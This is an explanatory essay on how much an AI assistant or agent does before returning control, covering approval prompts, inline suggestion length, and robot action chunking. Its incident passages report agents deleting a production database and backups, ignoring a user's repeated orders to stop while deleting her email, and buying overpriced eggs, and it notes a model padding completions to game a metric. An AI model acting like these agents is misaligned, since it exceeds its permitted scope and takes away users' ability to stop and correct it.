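# How much an AI assistant should do before it stops and returns control

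## What a stopping point is and what it costs

An AI assistant is a program that uses a language model to write text or do work for a person. Some assistants only make suggestions. In a code editor, for example, the assistant shows the rest of a line in grey, and the programmer accepts it or keeps typing. Other assistants, called agents, take actions, such as editing a file, running a command, clicking a button or sending a message. An agent normally takes many actions in a row and uses the result of each to choose the next. *How Claude Code works*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, gives an ordinary example in which a user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits the code and runs the tests again.

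A stopping point is a moment when the assistant stops acting and the person can decide what happens next. A turn is everything the assistant does between a message from the person and the next stopping point. It can be half a line of code or dozens of actions. Anthropic measured turns in real use by timing its agent from when it started working until it stopped, whether because it had finished, had a question or the user interrupted it.

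Developers set some stopping points when they build the product, users set others through its settings or the wording of a request, and the model chooses the rest as it works. A stop can come too soon or too late, and moving it to fix one problem tends to cause the other.

### A database with duplicate customers

Suppose the manager of a small online shop asks an agent to remove duplicate customers from the database and email those affected. The shop has 10,000 customer records. The agent has to read them, settle on a rule for what counts as a duplicate, list the matching pairs (say 300), move the orders from one record of each pair to the other, delete the emptied record, and write and send the email.

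The request is ambiguous. Two records with the same name and address may belong to one person who signed up twice, or to a mother and daughter. "Those affected" could mean everyone whose records changed, or only the people who must now log in with a different email address. The steps also differ in how easy they are to undo. Reading the records changes nothing, the shop can reverse a deletion if it has a recent backup, and an email can't be undone once it is sent.

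### The kinds of stop

A suggestion has no effect until the person accepts it. An agent in the shop that only made suggestions would write the deletion command and leave the manager to run it.

An agent uses an approval prompt to get permission for one particular action, and a clarifying question to find out what the person wants. Both halt the work, and they look much alike on a screen. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a framework for personal agents that handles the two separately. For an approval, the program pauses just before the action and shows the person the tool, the proposed arguments and the reason; the person can approve, refuse or change the action. When the agent lacks information, it asks a question and uses the answer in its next step of reasoning, as it would use a tool's output. Approving an action does not supply the missing information. For example, a manager may approve the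 deletion of one customer record without knowing that the agent treats a shared name and address as proof of a duplicate.

A checkpoint is a planned stop at which somebody checks the work so far before the agent builds on it. Submitting a plan before changing anything can serve as one. In Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, a checkpoint is instead a saved state the user can return to. "Restore point" is a clearer name for that, since a saved state lets the user go back without making the agent stop.

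In a handback, the assistant returns finished or partial work for review, along with any account it gives of that work. Even a product with no other stopping points has this one.

The assistant initiates all of these stops. In a user interrupt, the person forces a stop while the assistant is still working. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, includes a case in which a user asked for an update to a README, the file that introduces a project, and the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted it and sent the same request again, word for word. In Claude Code, pressing Escape interrupts the agent and cancels the action under way. The user can also type a correction without stopping the agent, which reads the message once its current actions finish.

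Interrupting an agent works only if the user is watching, notices the problem and acts faster than the agent. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who had just used commercial agents. Six said that being able to take control still left them unsure when to check.

In the shop, the choice of stop comes out roughly as follows.

| Where the agent stops | What the manager can catch | What the stop costs or leaves exposed |
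|---|---|---|
| Suggestion: it writes each command and waits | Any bad command, before it has an effect | The manager must understand database commands and run them all |
| Clarifying question: it asks what counts as a duplicate | A wrong rule, before any work rests on it | The job waits for an answer that the data might have supplied |
| Checkpoint: it shows the 300 pairs before changing anything | Pairs that are really two people | The manager has a long list to read |
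| Approval prompt: it asks just before deleting | A deletion that should not happen | One prompt for all 300 shows little; 300 prompts take most of an hour |
| Handback: it reports when the emails have gone | Whatever the final state and the report reveal | Real customers may be missing, and the emails are in people's inboxes |

### Stopping too soon

The most obvious drawback of an early stop is delay. If the agent stops to ask a question a minute after the manager has gone to lunch, no work gets done for an hour.

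Early stops also use up attention. If the agent asks before each of the 300 deletions and the manager needs ten seconds per answer, the manager spends fifty minutes on a job they wanted to hand off. One of Zhou and colleagues' interviewees would "rather do it myself" than check every step. The oversight burden is the time and attention a person spends checking, approving, answering and repairing. A heavy burden can make the checks less reliable. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, list "rubber stamping", in which people who have lost interest take less care over what they approve, among the open problems for agents that come to the user only for approval.

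A stop can also pull the person out of other work, which takes effort to pick up again, and someone who has been away must first find out what the agent has been doing. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that passing a decision to a person is ineffective if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. Such a stop disrupts the person as much as a useful one but catches no mistakes. Designers can avoid some of this disruption. *Calm Agent* (2026), a proposal for agents whose users check in only occasionally, recommends that any decision that can wait be held in the task until the user comes back.

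### Stopping too late

When an agent stops late, one error can cause others. If the shop's agent picks a bad matching rule, it uses that rule to decide which orders to move and what to delete, then writes to customers about the result, and somebody has to find the original error afterward.

Zhou and colleagues watched eight participants do this across five tasks, including planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. In four of the five tasks, participants checked the work only at the end. Most compared the result with what they had wanted, went through the history from the beginning to find the first wrong step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there. In the trip-planning task, the agent's list of activities showed a click on July 4th, but the screenshot had July 9th selected. Participants got as far as a correction in 33 of 40 trials.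 Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. The sample is small and current agents fail less often, but rarer errors are no easier to find in a long history.

A rollback means returning to the last state known to be good and redoing the work from there. The later the assistant stops, the further back it may have to go.

The agent can also do competent work on the wrong goal. In one of the 695 documented incidents analysed in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in the neighbourhood, and the agent bought a dozen for about $31. People often answer such a turn with pushback, a message that corrects or rejects the assistant's work or reports a failure. One user in *SWE-chat* reverted work the agent had already committed and asked for a completely different approach.

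Even when nothing has gone wrong, a later stop leaves more to review. Before the deletion, the shop's manager only has to check one list of paired records. Once the emails have been sent, the manager also has to check the moved orders, the deleted records and the messages themselves. A mistake in the pairing is also harder to see by then, because one record of each pair has been deleted.

Some effects cannot be reversed. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that was doing a routine task for a company called PocketOS when it deleted the production database and every volume-level backup in roughly nine seconds. Returning control afterwards could not help, and hardly anyone could have interrupted the agent in time. In another incident, a user saw an agent start to delete her email and repeatedly told it to stop, without effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process,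 more than 200 messages were permanently lost. These cases come from public incident records, so they show what can happen but not how often.

Restore points can reduce the harm from stopping too late. Claude Code copies a file before editing it, so the user can go back to the earlier version. But Anthropic warns that the copies cover only file changes, not actions on databases and other remote systems. They would not undo the shop's deletions or emails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists deleting files and sending emails among the actions that should always wait for approval.

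### Direct control, delegation and levels of automation

Interface researchers argued about how much to hand over to software long before language models. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records their debate on the question at two conferences. Ben Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for programs in which people work by "rapid, incremental, and reversible actions" and see each result at once. Every action in such a program ends in a stopping point that takes the user little effort. Shneiderman argued that people who keep control in this way are willing to take responsibility for what they do.

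Pattie Maes replied that people use computers for more and more tasks, and that overloaded people have to delegate. One of the agents from Maes's laboratory sold second-hand CDs. The owner could tell it to ask $12, go no lower than $9 and take up to two months, and then leave it to bargain. Maes accepted some loss of control over details, much as a car owner does with a mechanic, provided that users never felt out of control. Maes also said that the two of them had been studying different problems, because Shneiderman worked with trained professionals and well-organised data, while Maes worked with ordinary people on a web that kept changing. That seems right, and it implies that neither position holds in general, because the right amount of delegation depends on the job.

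In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and defined ten levels of automation that became widely influential. At level one, the computer gives no help. At level five, it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto the action, and at level ten it acts alone and ignores the human. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) applied levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Under this scheme, the shop's agent could find the duplicates without help and still need a person's approval before deleting one.

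Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy for AI agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the level as a design decision, separate from capability, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action.

None of these scales fixes a stopping point. An agent whose user is an approver has to ask before consequential actions, but the level doesn't specify whether removing 300 records is one action or 300. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. Products also mix levels within a single job. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that a mode in Claude Code sets only the baseline, and that users add rules to pre-approve or block particular tools. The shop could let such an agent read anything and still bar it from sending email.

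The incidents support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues sorted theirs into 453 at low autonomy and 242 at high autonomy, and all 12 of their failure types appeared in both groups. Two groups make a coarse scale, and autonomy did change the form a failure took, from a wrong answer to a wrong action. But they trace that form to more specific factors: how much the agent completed between points of user involvement, whether any of those points came before the consequential step, and whether anyone could undo the effect.

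Where to stop in a particular job therefore depends mostly on three quantities: how likely an error is, how much work it takes to find and repair, and how much a stop burdens the person. In the shop, a mistake in reading the records is unlikely and easy to fix, so a stop there would be a waste. A poor matching rule is quite likely. Correcting it takes a few minutes while the pairs are still a list and perhaps days once the records are gone, so the list is a good place for a checkpoint. Zhou and colleagues estimate all three quantities to calculate where the checks in a long task should fall, measuring the last two in seconds of working time. Seconds are a poor measure for the last step of the shop's job, because an email sent to the wrong customers can't be recalled.

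## Choosing the length of an inline suggestion

An inline suggestion is grey text in an editor that a person accepts, usually by pressing Tab, or ignores by continuing to type. Its length determines how much the assistant writes before the person decides whether to accept it. This is the safest kind of stopping point because an ignored suggestion changes nothing. It is also the most frequent. One of GitHub's suggestion models runs many times a minute, so a second or two of wasted reading adds up over a day.

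### When a suggestion appears and where it ends

The editor sends the code around the cursor to a language model, which returns a continuation. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examines a version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that offered a suggestion whenever the programmer paused. Other products set more conditions. GitHub tuned a threshold so that its next-edit suggestions, which propose changes to existing code as well as new lines, appear only when they are likely to be useful.

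The simplest place to end a suggestion is the end of the line. Meta started there with CodeCompose, the assistant it built for its own engineers. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta moved to longer suggestions. A single-line suggestion stopped at the line break or after 25 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It appeared only if there was nothing but closing brackets to the right of the cursor, so it never pushed existing code sideways.

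Meta's CodeCompose ends a suggestion of several lines at the end of the current block of code, with a limit of 120 tokens. A block is a group of lines such as the body of a function or the lines that run only if some condition holds, and blocks can be nested inside one another. CodeCompose offers several lines when the cursor is at the end of the innermost block, a line that opens a new block, or a notebook cell, and when the engineer presses a shortcut key. If the model finishes one function and starts another, the software removes the second before the engineer sees it.

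Meta adopted these rules because its engineers found early multi-line suggestions "jarring". Grey text appeared in the middle of a block and pushed down the lines below it, often while someone was reading them. One engineer complained of having to look away from the line they were writing to work out what had happened. When a suggestion appears at the end of a block, the lines it moves belong to an outer block, where the engineer is probably not working.

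Longer suggestions also take longer to generate, and a suggestion becomes obsolete if the user types again before it appears. When Meta released multi-line suggestions, they took a median of two seconds, and engineers saw fewer suggestions because they kept typing before one could appear. Meta cut the median to 0.75 seconds and added a small spinner to show that a suggestion was coming. Within about two and a half months, the number of suggestions displayed was close to its old level.

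### What Meta gained from longer suggestions

After the release, engineers accepted about 29% of single-line suggestions and about the same share of multi-line ones, counting only those shown for more than 0.75 seconds. Multi-line suggestions made up 16% of the suggestions displayed but 42% of the characters accepted. Since the acceptance rates were about the same, an accepted multi-line suggestion contained, on average, nearly four times as much text as an accepted single-line one.

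Dunay and colleagues also report keystrokes saved, which they define as accepted characters divided by the characters the engineer typed. This rose from 9% to 13% with the release. Multi-line suggestions added five points, while single-line suggestions lost one, partly because multi-line suggestions appeared in some places where single-line ones would have. A better model then raised the total to 17%, so length accounts for only half of the overall increase. The new model helped multi-line suggestions more, though, raising their contribution by 40%, compared with 25% for single-line ones.

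The equal acceptance rates do not show that people accept long suggestions as readily as short ones, because the two kinds appeared in different places. The start of a new function, where the engineer has just typed its name, may be an unusually easy place to guess what comes next. A fair test would vary the length at the same cursor position. One engineer said that the first lines of some suggestions were good but the rest got "a bit too ambitious", as one would expect if acceptance falls when a suggestion continues past what the code already makes clear. Still, fewer than 0.1% of users turned the multi-line feature off.

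### Accepted, edited and kept

An editor can record whether it displayed a suggestion, whether the person accepted it, how they edited it and how much of it remained later. The most common measure, the acceptance rate, uses only the first two. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) defines it as the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept, and reports 27% for Copilot. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports about 30% for cloud-based completion in JetBrains editors. Models improved greatly in between. The products differ, but the similar figures are a reason to doubt that acceptance tracks how much help people get, since a tool with a better model can attempt harder suggestions.

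The acceptance rate can fall even when people get more out of the tool. When Meta made its model faster, the tool showed 26% more suggestions and engineers accepted 17% more in total, but the acceptance rate dropped slightly. Some of the extra suggestions probably appeared when the engineer was unlikely to want one.

Measures of acceptance also include text that people later delete. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) tracked what happened to suggestions after people accepted them. Ansible is a language for automating the management of computer systems. A Lightspeed user describes a task in a line of plain English, presses Enter and gets a block of code averaging about six lines. The analysis covers 3,910 people who used the service on more than one day and received 62,099 suggestions.

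| What users did | Suggestions | Share of all displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at first | 40,938 | 65.9% |
| Accepted and left unedited | 24,811 | 40.0% |
| Accepted and changed by less than half | 5,672 | 9.1% |
| Accepted, then changed the module (the part that sets the action), with few other edits | 306 | 0.5% |
| Accepted and changed by half or more | 2,713 | 4.4% |
| Accepted and then deleted | 7,436 | 12.0% |

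Sahoo and colleagues count only unedited and lightly edited suggestions as "strong" acceptances, which gives a strong acceptance rate of 49.1%. This excludes a quarter of the suggestions that users accepted. The researchers suggest that some users accepted a suggestion just to read it properly, because grey text is hard to review, and then deleted it. Others may have been trying out different descriptions.

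The stricter count also wrongly treats some correct suggestions as rejections. Of 1,710 accepted suggestions in which the user changed the module name, there were 346 in which the user only replaced the full name with a shorter form of it. The 49.1% figure isn't comparable with Meta's 29%, because a Lightspeed user has asked for the code and most CodeCompose users have not.

JetBrains uses two further measures, which *Full Line Code Completion* (2024) defines. The ratio of completed code is the share of all characters written that came from any kind of completion. It accounts for length, since a long suggestion adds more characters than a short one. The persistence rate is the share of accepted code that remains in the file after some time, so it would reflect most of Lightspeed's deletions.

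The choice of measure can affect the length of suggestions. A team should expect them to be too short if it rewards only acceptance, and padded if it rewards only the amount of text. GitHub reports in *The road to better completions* (October 2025) that it originally optimised Copilot for acceptance, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It began to optimise for accepted and retained characters as well. An early model trained this way padded its completions with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones. The released model increased accepted and retained characters by 20% and acceptance by 12%.

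### Showing fewer suggestions

An assistant can also choose not to make a suggestion. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* concludes from a 30% acceptance rate that JetBrains could probably avoid generating about two-thirds of its completions without much effect on users. To do this, JetBrains would need to predict which completions users would reject.

Such predictions can fail in practice. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) reports a two-week trial in which 34 developers used an editor with one of four filters or no filter. A filter that blocks unwanted suggestions should raise the acceptance rate of the rest. With the best filter, the acceptance rate was 101% of the rate without a filter. With the other three, it was between 45% and 85% of that rate, so those filters were blocking suggestions that people would have wanted.

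GitHub had more success by training the model itself to make suggestions less often. Developers complained that next-edit suggestions appeared too often, so the company added training examples in which the model should suggest nothing. It tested each new release on a small share of real requests and compared it with the version then in use. The last column below estimates the change in the total number of suggestions developers accepted by multiplying the first two changes, treating both as relative.

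| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding suggestions | Total accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | about +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | about 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | about −4% |

In May, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before while seeing almost a fifth fewer. In November, they missed a few useful suggestions but avoided many more useless ones. Some developers told GitHub they wanted suggestions more often, and GitHub is exploring a version of the model that adapts to each person.

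### How long people spend checking

Showing fewer suggestions helps only if the unwanted ones take up meaningful time. To measure this, Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers complete short tasks with Copilot, then label what they had been doing at each point in recordings of their sessions. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the time, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14%. The study had no comparison group without Copilot, so it doesn't show whether the assistant saved time overall.

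Programmers did much of this checking after they had pressed Tab. Some accepted a suggestion to see it in the editor's normal colours, others to see what Copilot would suggest next. When programmers put off checking, they spent an average of 3.3 seconds on the suggestion by the simplest measure, and 15.2 seconds with the later checking included. A product that measures only the time between display and acceptance will badly underestimate how long programmers spend reading suggestions.

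Programmers later edited 53% of the accepted suggestions they had put off checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked before accepting. Putting off the check may not have caused all of that difference, because programmers may do it mostly with suggestions that are visibly incomplete.

Surprisingly, the suggestions that people put off checking were barely longer, averaging 76 characters against 69. Whether a suggestion can be judged by itself may matter more. In one example, Copilot wrote a class one line at a time, and an early line called a function that did not exist yet. The programmer could not tell whether the line was right until Copilot suggested the function several steps later. Four short suggestions like these let the programmer stop four times, but at most of those points the programmer can't make a proper decision. This is another reason to end a suggestion where a block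 ends.

The recordings also indicate when to withhold a suggestion. Programmers often wrote a comment to tell Copilot what they wanted, and they accepted only 10.7% of the 234 suggestions that appeared as they wrote. Mozannar and colleagues propose waiting until the comment is finished and then offering several options. The programmer would have to press a key to signal what they are doing, or the editor would have to predict it. The study had too little data for accurate predictions.

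### Calculating the net gain

These considerations fit into a simple formula for the time that one displayed suggestion saves on average:

**net gain = acceptance rate × typing time saved − reading time**

A person reads each suggestion but saves typing time only if they accept it. Suppose, for illustration, that one line takes 8 seconds to type and 1.5 seconds to read, while five lines take 40 seconds to type and 6 to read. At Meta's acceptance rate of 29%, suggesting one line saves an average of 0.29 × 8 − 1.5, or about 0.8 seconds, and suggesting five lines saves 0.29 × 40 − 6, or 5.6 seconds. Five lines would save more time than one as long as their acceptance rate stayed above about 17%.

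That comparison slightly overstates the long suggestion's advantage, because someone who gets one line can get another on the next line. Five single-line suggestions would save about 4.1 seconds in total, and a five-line suggestion would need an acceptance rate of about 25% to match that. At 29%, the five-line suggestion still saves more time, but there is much less room for acceptance to fall. If the person stops typing to wait for the longer suggestion, the wait also reduces the time saved. Meta's original two-second wait would reduce it from 5.6 seconds to 3.6.

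The formula also helps in deciding whether to show fewer suggestions. With the illustrative figures above, 100 one-line suggestions save a total of 82 seconds. Applying the changes from GitHub's November release leaves about 75 suggestions, of which people accept nearly 28 instead of 29. The total saving rises to about 108 seconds, because people avoid reading 25 suggestions and lose little more than one acceptance.

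The formula should use the share of suggestions that people keep, rather than the share they accept. Lightspeed users kept roughly three-quarters of the suggestions they accepted, by the stricter count. If the same were true of the five-line suggestions, the effective rate would drop from 29% to about 22%, and the gain from 5.6 seconds to 2.6. A designer who used the raw acceptance rate would therefore overestimate the gain by about a factor of two.

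### When the person accepts an error

So far, the worst outcome has been some wasted reading. But people sometimes accept code that is wrong and don't notice. One of the programmers in the Copilot study worried that bugs could "sneak-in and go unnoticed". Including this risk adds a term:

**net gain = acceptance rate × (typing time saved − chance of a missed error × repair time) − reading time**

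The chance of a missed error should include only errors the person would not have made typing the code by hand. Repair time includes finding the error, which may take much longer than fixing it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of accepted one-line suggestions contain a missed error that takes one minute to repair. Five lines have more places where an error can go unnoticed, so suppose that 10% of accepted five-line suggestions contain one and that repairing it takes three minutes.

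| | One line | Five lines |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain before errors | 0.8 s | 5.6 s |
| Average repair time per accepted suggestion | 1.2 s | 18 s |
| Average repair time per displayed suggestion | 0.3 s | 5.2 s |
| Net gain after errors | 0.5 s | 0.4 s |

The large advantage of the longer suggestion has disappeared, and with slightly worse assumptions the longer suggestion would lose time overall. But allowing for errors does not always favour short suggestions. If both lengths had the same 2% chance of a missed error, and each error took a minute to repair, the five-line suggestion would still gain more than five seconds.

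The result depends heavily on how long an error can take to fix. With these figures, five-line suggestions break even when repairs average about 19 seconds per accepted suggestion. If a missed error takes an hour to track down, they reach that point with one such error in roughly 190 accepted suggestions. Single-line suggestions reach it at about one in 1,300, because they save so little typing. When errors take that long to track down, it would be better to show suggestions only where the model is very likely to be right, or to make errors easier to catch with automatic tests, than to rely on shortening suggestions to one line.

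No single suggestion length suits every kind of code. Repetitive code that the programmer knows well is quick to read, and mistakes in it tend to stand out. An unfamiliar calculation of the same length may take far more thought to check. Neither the number of lines nor the acceptance rate distinguishes the two.

### Sentences, paragraphs and whole messages

Unlike the code records, two experiments with ordinary prose directly varied the length of suggestions. Both used versions of GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models.

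In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024), 131 people each wrote three short argumentative essays: one without help, one with next-sentence suggestions and one with next-paragraph suggestions. Writers pressed Tab to get up to five options. Compared with unaided writing, sentence suggestions lowered essay quality by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale and did not significantly change speed. Paragraph suggestions raised quality by 0.18 points and speed by about a fifth.

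Writers' sense of ownership of the text fell by 3.7 points on a 20-point scale with sentence suggestions and by 5.7 with paragraph suggestions. Satisfaction dropped by about two points with either. Paragraph suggestions improved quality most for people who did not write regularly, by around half a point, and produced no measurable improvement for the few professional writers.

Dhillon and colleagues think that sentence suggestions may interrupt a writer's train of thought. That is plausible, but because of the order of the tasks, practice with the tool may also explain part of the advantage of paragraph suggestions. In two of the three sequences, people used paragraph suggestions immediately after sentence suggestions, and the study found better writing after that switch. In the third, they used paragraph suggestions first, then wrote an essay unaided, then used sentence suggestions, so nobody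 switched directly from paragraphs to sentences.

The difference in speed was much larger in an experiment on email. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to act as a legislator's staff and answer three letters from constituents. A third had no help, a third could request suggested sentences, and a third could request a complete draft.

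| | No help | Sentences | Whole message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for three replies | 16.4 min | 15.8 min | 8.5 min |
| Share of the final text from suggestions | 0% | 51% | 76% |
| Helpfulness as rated by readers (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

People given whole drafts finished in about half the time, and readers found their replies more helpful. Their replies were also shorter than unaided ones, but Fu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the time per word.

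The sentence group lost much of its potential gain because its members spent almost four minutes reading and choosing between suggestions, or around 12 seconds per request. They also still had to plan the reply themselves. Part of that time was due to the design, which showed five options for each request. When writing a sentence, the model saw only a small part of the letter or the draft, and a 20-token limit sometimes cut it off before it had made a point. A current model given the whole letter would probably write better sentences, so the experiment likely overstates the disadvantage of short suggestions.

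A whole draft leaves the person with one large decision, and in about a quarter of cases participants sent the draft unchanged. Even so, replies that people could edit scored 0.69 on average, against 0.62 for raw drafts from the same model, so the review seems to have helped.

The sentence group felt more strongly that they had written the emails themselves. But even short suggestions can weaken that feeling. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) tested deliberately small suggestions with 176 people and found that generic ones reduced writers' sense of ownership by about one point out of seven, although the work felt easier.

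A formula that measures only time leaves out this loss. Few people will mind if most of the words in a routine reply came from a draft, but the loss matters more when the reader expects to hear from a particular person. The participants who had used whole drafts were keen to answer their own email that way, but were less comfortable with their legislators using drafts to reply to them.

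## How errors build up over an unbroken run of actions

Unlike a suggestion in an editor, an agent's action takes effect at once, and later actions build on it. How far a mistake spreads depends on how often the agent checks its results and returns control to a person.

The best measurements of how often to check results come from robotics. Robots often work in action chunks, where a model chooses a series of movements together and the robot carries them out without checking the results in between. Researchers can vary the chunk length and count how often the robot finishes the same task.

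### What a robot gains and loses by not looking

Many robots learn by imitating recordings of people who did the task by remote control. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) tested a model that predicts many movements from one observation. In two simulated tasks, handing over a cube and fitting a peg into a socket, the average success rate was 1% when the robot looked after every movement and 44% when it looked after every 100. The rate was slightly lower at 200 and 400. The study's real robots made 50 movements a second, so 100 movements take two seconds.

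Looking less often helps partly because the robot has fewer chances to go wrong. A task of 400 movements involves 400 separate choices if the robot looks each time, but only four if it looks after every 100. Looking less often also helps with pauses in the recordings. If a person hesitated before gripping something, a model whose input covers only the present moment can't measure how long the pause has lasted, and the robot may stay still indefinitely. It also helps when people do the same task in different ways, because a robot that chooses afresh after every movement can switch back and forth between going over an obstacle and going under it.

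A robot carrying out a long chunk of actions can't react to surprises until the chunk ends. Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) show in *Bidirectional Decoding* that the best chunk length depends on how predictable the world is. In their simplest test, a demonstrator moves along a line of eleven positions and pauses in the middle, and the learner has to reproduce the pause. When every step forward succeeded, chunks of ten actions reproduced it exactly. When 20% of steps failed, chunks of five did best, and when 40% failed, it was best to observe again after every action.

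The same pattern appeared on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. The table gives success rates for different amounts of noise added to the robot's movements.

| Noise level | Looks only between chunks | Looks after every movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 48.9% |
| 1.0 | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| 1.5 | 13.0% | 29.5% |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, express the trade-off as a formula. Suppose a task takes L movements in chunks of e movements each, so that there are L/e chunks. Each join between chunks costs c, because the robot may jerk or change its plan. Within a chunk, the robot drifts away from what an expert would do, and the loss from drift grows slightly faster than the chunk's length, as k × e × log e. The total is then:

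**total loss = (L/e) × (c + k × e × log e) = L × (c/e + k × log e)**

Longer chunks reduce the loss from joins and increase the loss from drift. The total loss is lowest when e = c/k, so if the loss from a join, c, is ten times k, the best chunk has ten movements. Both c and k are hard to measure on a real robot, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues use the formula only to show that a best length exists.

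In tests of a model that planned 50 movements at a time, the success rate on one group of simulated tasks was 94.9% when the robot carried out ten movements before looking again and 71.5% when it carried out all 50. A real robot arm often hesitated or stalled when it carried out five or fewer movements at a time, because each plan began with tiny movements. At 20 to 40 movements, it often reached too far or hit the work surface, and beyond 40 it frequently dropped things.

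### Making it cheaper to look

Long chunks have an advantage partly because robots join short ones badly. A robot typically stops while its model computes the next chunk, and the new chunk may not continue smoothly from the old one. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes a method that computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. The method treats the movements that will happen during the computation as fixed and makes the rest of the new chunk follow on from them.

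With this method, robots in simulation always did better when they looked more often. On six real tasks, including lighting a match, robots also got more done per minute than when they paused between chunks. An extra delay of 200 milliseconds didn't affect them, but the robots that paused became steadily slower. The method needs some extra computing time during the task. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) avoids this by moving the correction into training. In the formula, both methods reduce the penalty for a join, which makes the best chunk shorter.

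The best length also changes within a task. Zhao, Bogdanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies*, trained a small add-on to set how much of each chunk a robot carries out. When two arms joined a needle to a syringe, the add-on set long runs while the arms moved through empty space and short ones while they aligned and inserted the needle. On a task with three pegs, it raised success by 23% on average compared with a fixed length of six movements. Some of that gain came from the choice of comparison, since six was the best fixed length at low noise but two did better at higher noise.

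Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate the right length from the model's internal attention weights, which indicate how far ahead its predictions are reliable. On their main simulated benchmark, with 50-movement plans, this beat the best fixed length by half a percentage point or less. Its main benefit there was that the researchers didn't have to test every length. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) proposes generating several candidate chunks, predicting their consequences, and acting only as far as the predictions agree, a rule that would also make sense for software.

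### Batches of commands

A coding agent can put several commands on one line or write a script that does a whole job. In the online shop, one script could merge all 300 pairs of customer records. That would be fast, and every pair would be treated the same way. But if the twelfth pair were a mother and daughter, the agent would find out only after the script had deleted one of their records and gone on to the other 288 pairs.

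A batch can contain simple checks. In many command-line programs, putting && between two commands means that the second runs only if the first succeeds, while a semicolon means that it runs either way. But && catches only failures that the computer reports. If the first command deletes the wrong record without producing an error, the second still runs.

Agents can also look at a result without learning much from it. After editing a file, an agent usually sees that the edit went through, but it doesn't know whether the program still works until it runs the program or a test. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested seven coding models and found that only 6% to 14% of editing steps led to a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run, so most edits built on earlier ones that the agent had not tested. They also tried two ways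 of automatically reminding agents to check after an edit. On one benchmark, these raised average success by 3.5 and 5.4 percentage points. On another, one raised it by 3.6 points and the other lowered it by 0.3.

The comparison with robots has limits. Files mostly stay where they are while an agent works, so a plan for editing them goes out of date more slowly than a plan for catching a moving cup. More importantly, a robot that takes a new picture and a coding agent that runs a test are both doing their own checks, without returning control to the person. An agent that examines the result of every command has the shortest possible action chunk, yet it can work for an hour without reaching a stopping point. Shorter chunks help an agent notice surprises, but they don't help much if it has misunderstood the request, because it will compare every result with the wrong goal.

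### Multiplying the chances

A common argument for frequent checks is based on per-step accuracy, the probability that an action is right given that every action before it was right. If that probability is p at every step, the chance that n actions in a row are all right is pⁿ.

| Per-step accuracy | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
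| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that gets each action right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 actions without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent take about ten times as many actions with the same chance of making no errors.

But the formula gives the chance of a run with no errors, which equals the chance of success only if the agent never recovers from an error. Coding agents often recover. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs, of which 610 succeeded. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. The other successful runs, about 177, had no errors, so the chance of an error-free run was about 10%, while the chance of success was 34%.

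A small change to the formula accounts for recovery. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting harm, (1 − p) × (1 − r) of its actions introduce a lasting error. Suppose an agent with 99% accuracy per action repairs 70% of its errors. Then 0.3% of its actions introduce a lasting error, and its chance of completing 100 actions without one rises from 37% to about 74%.

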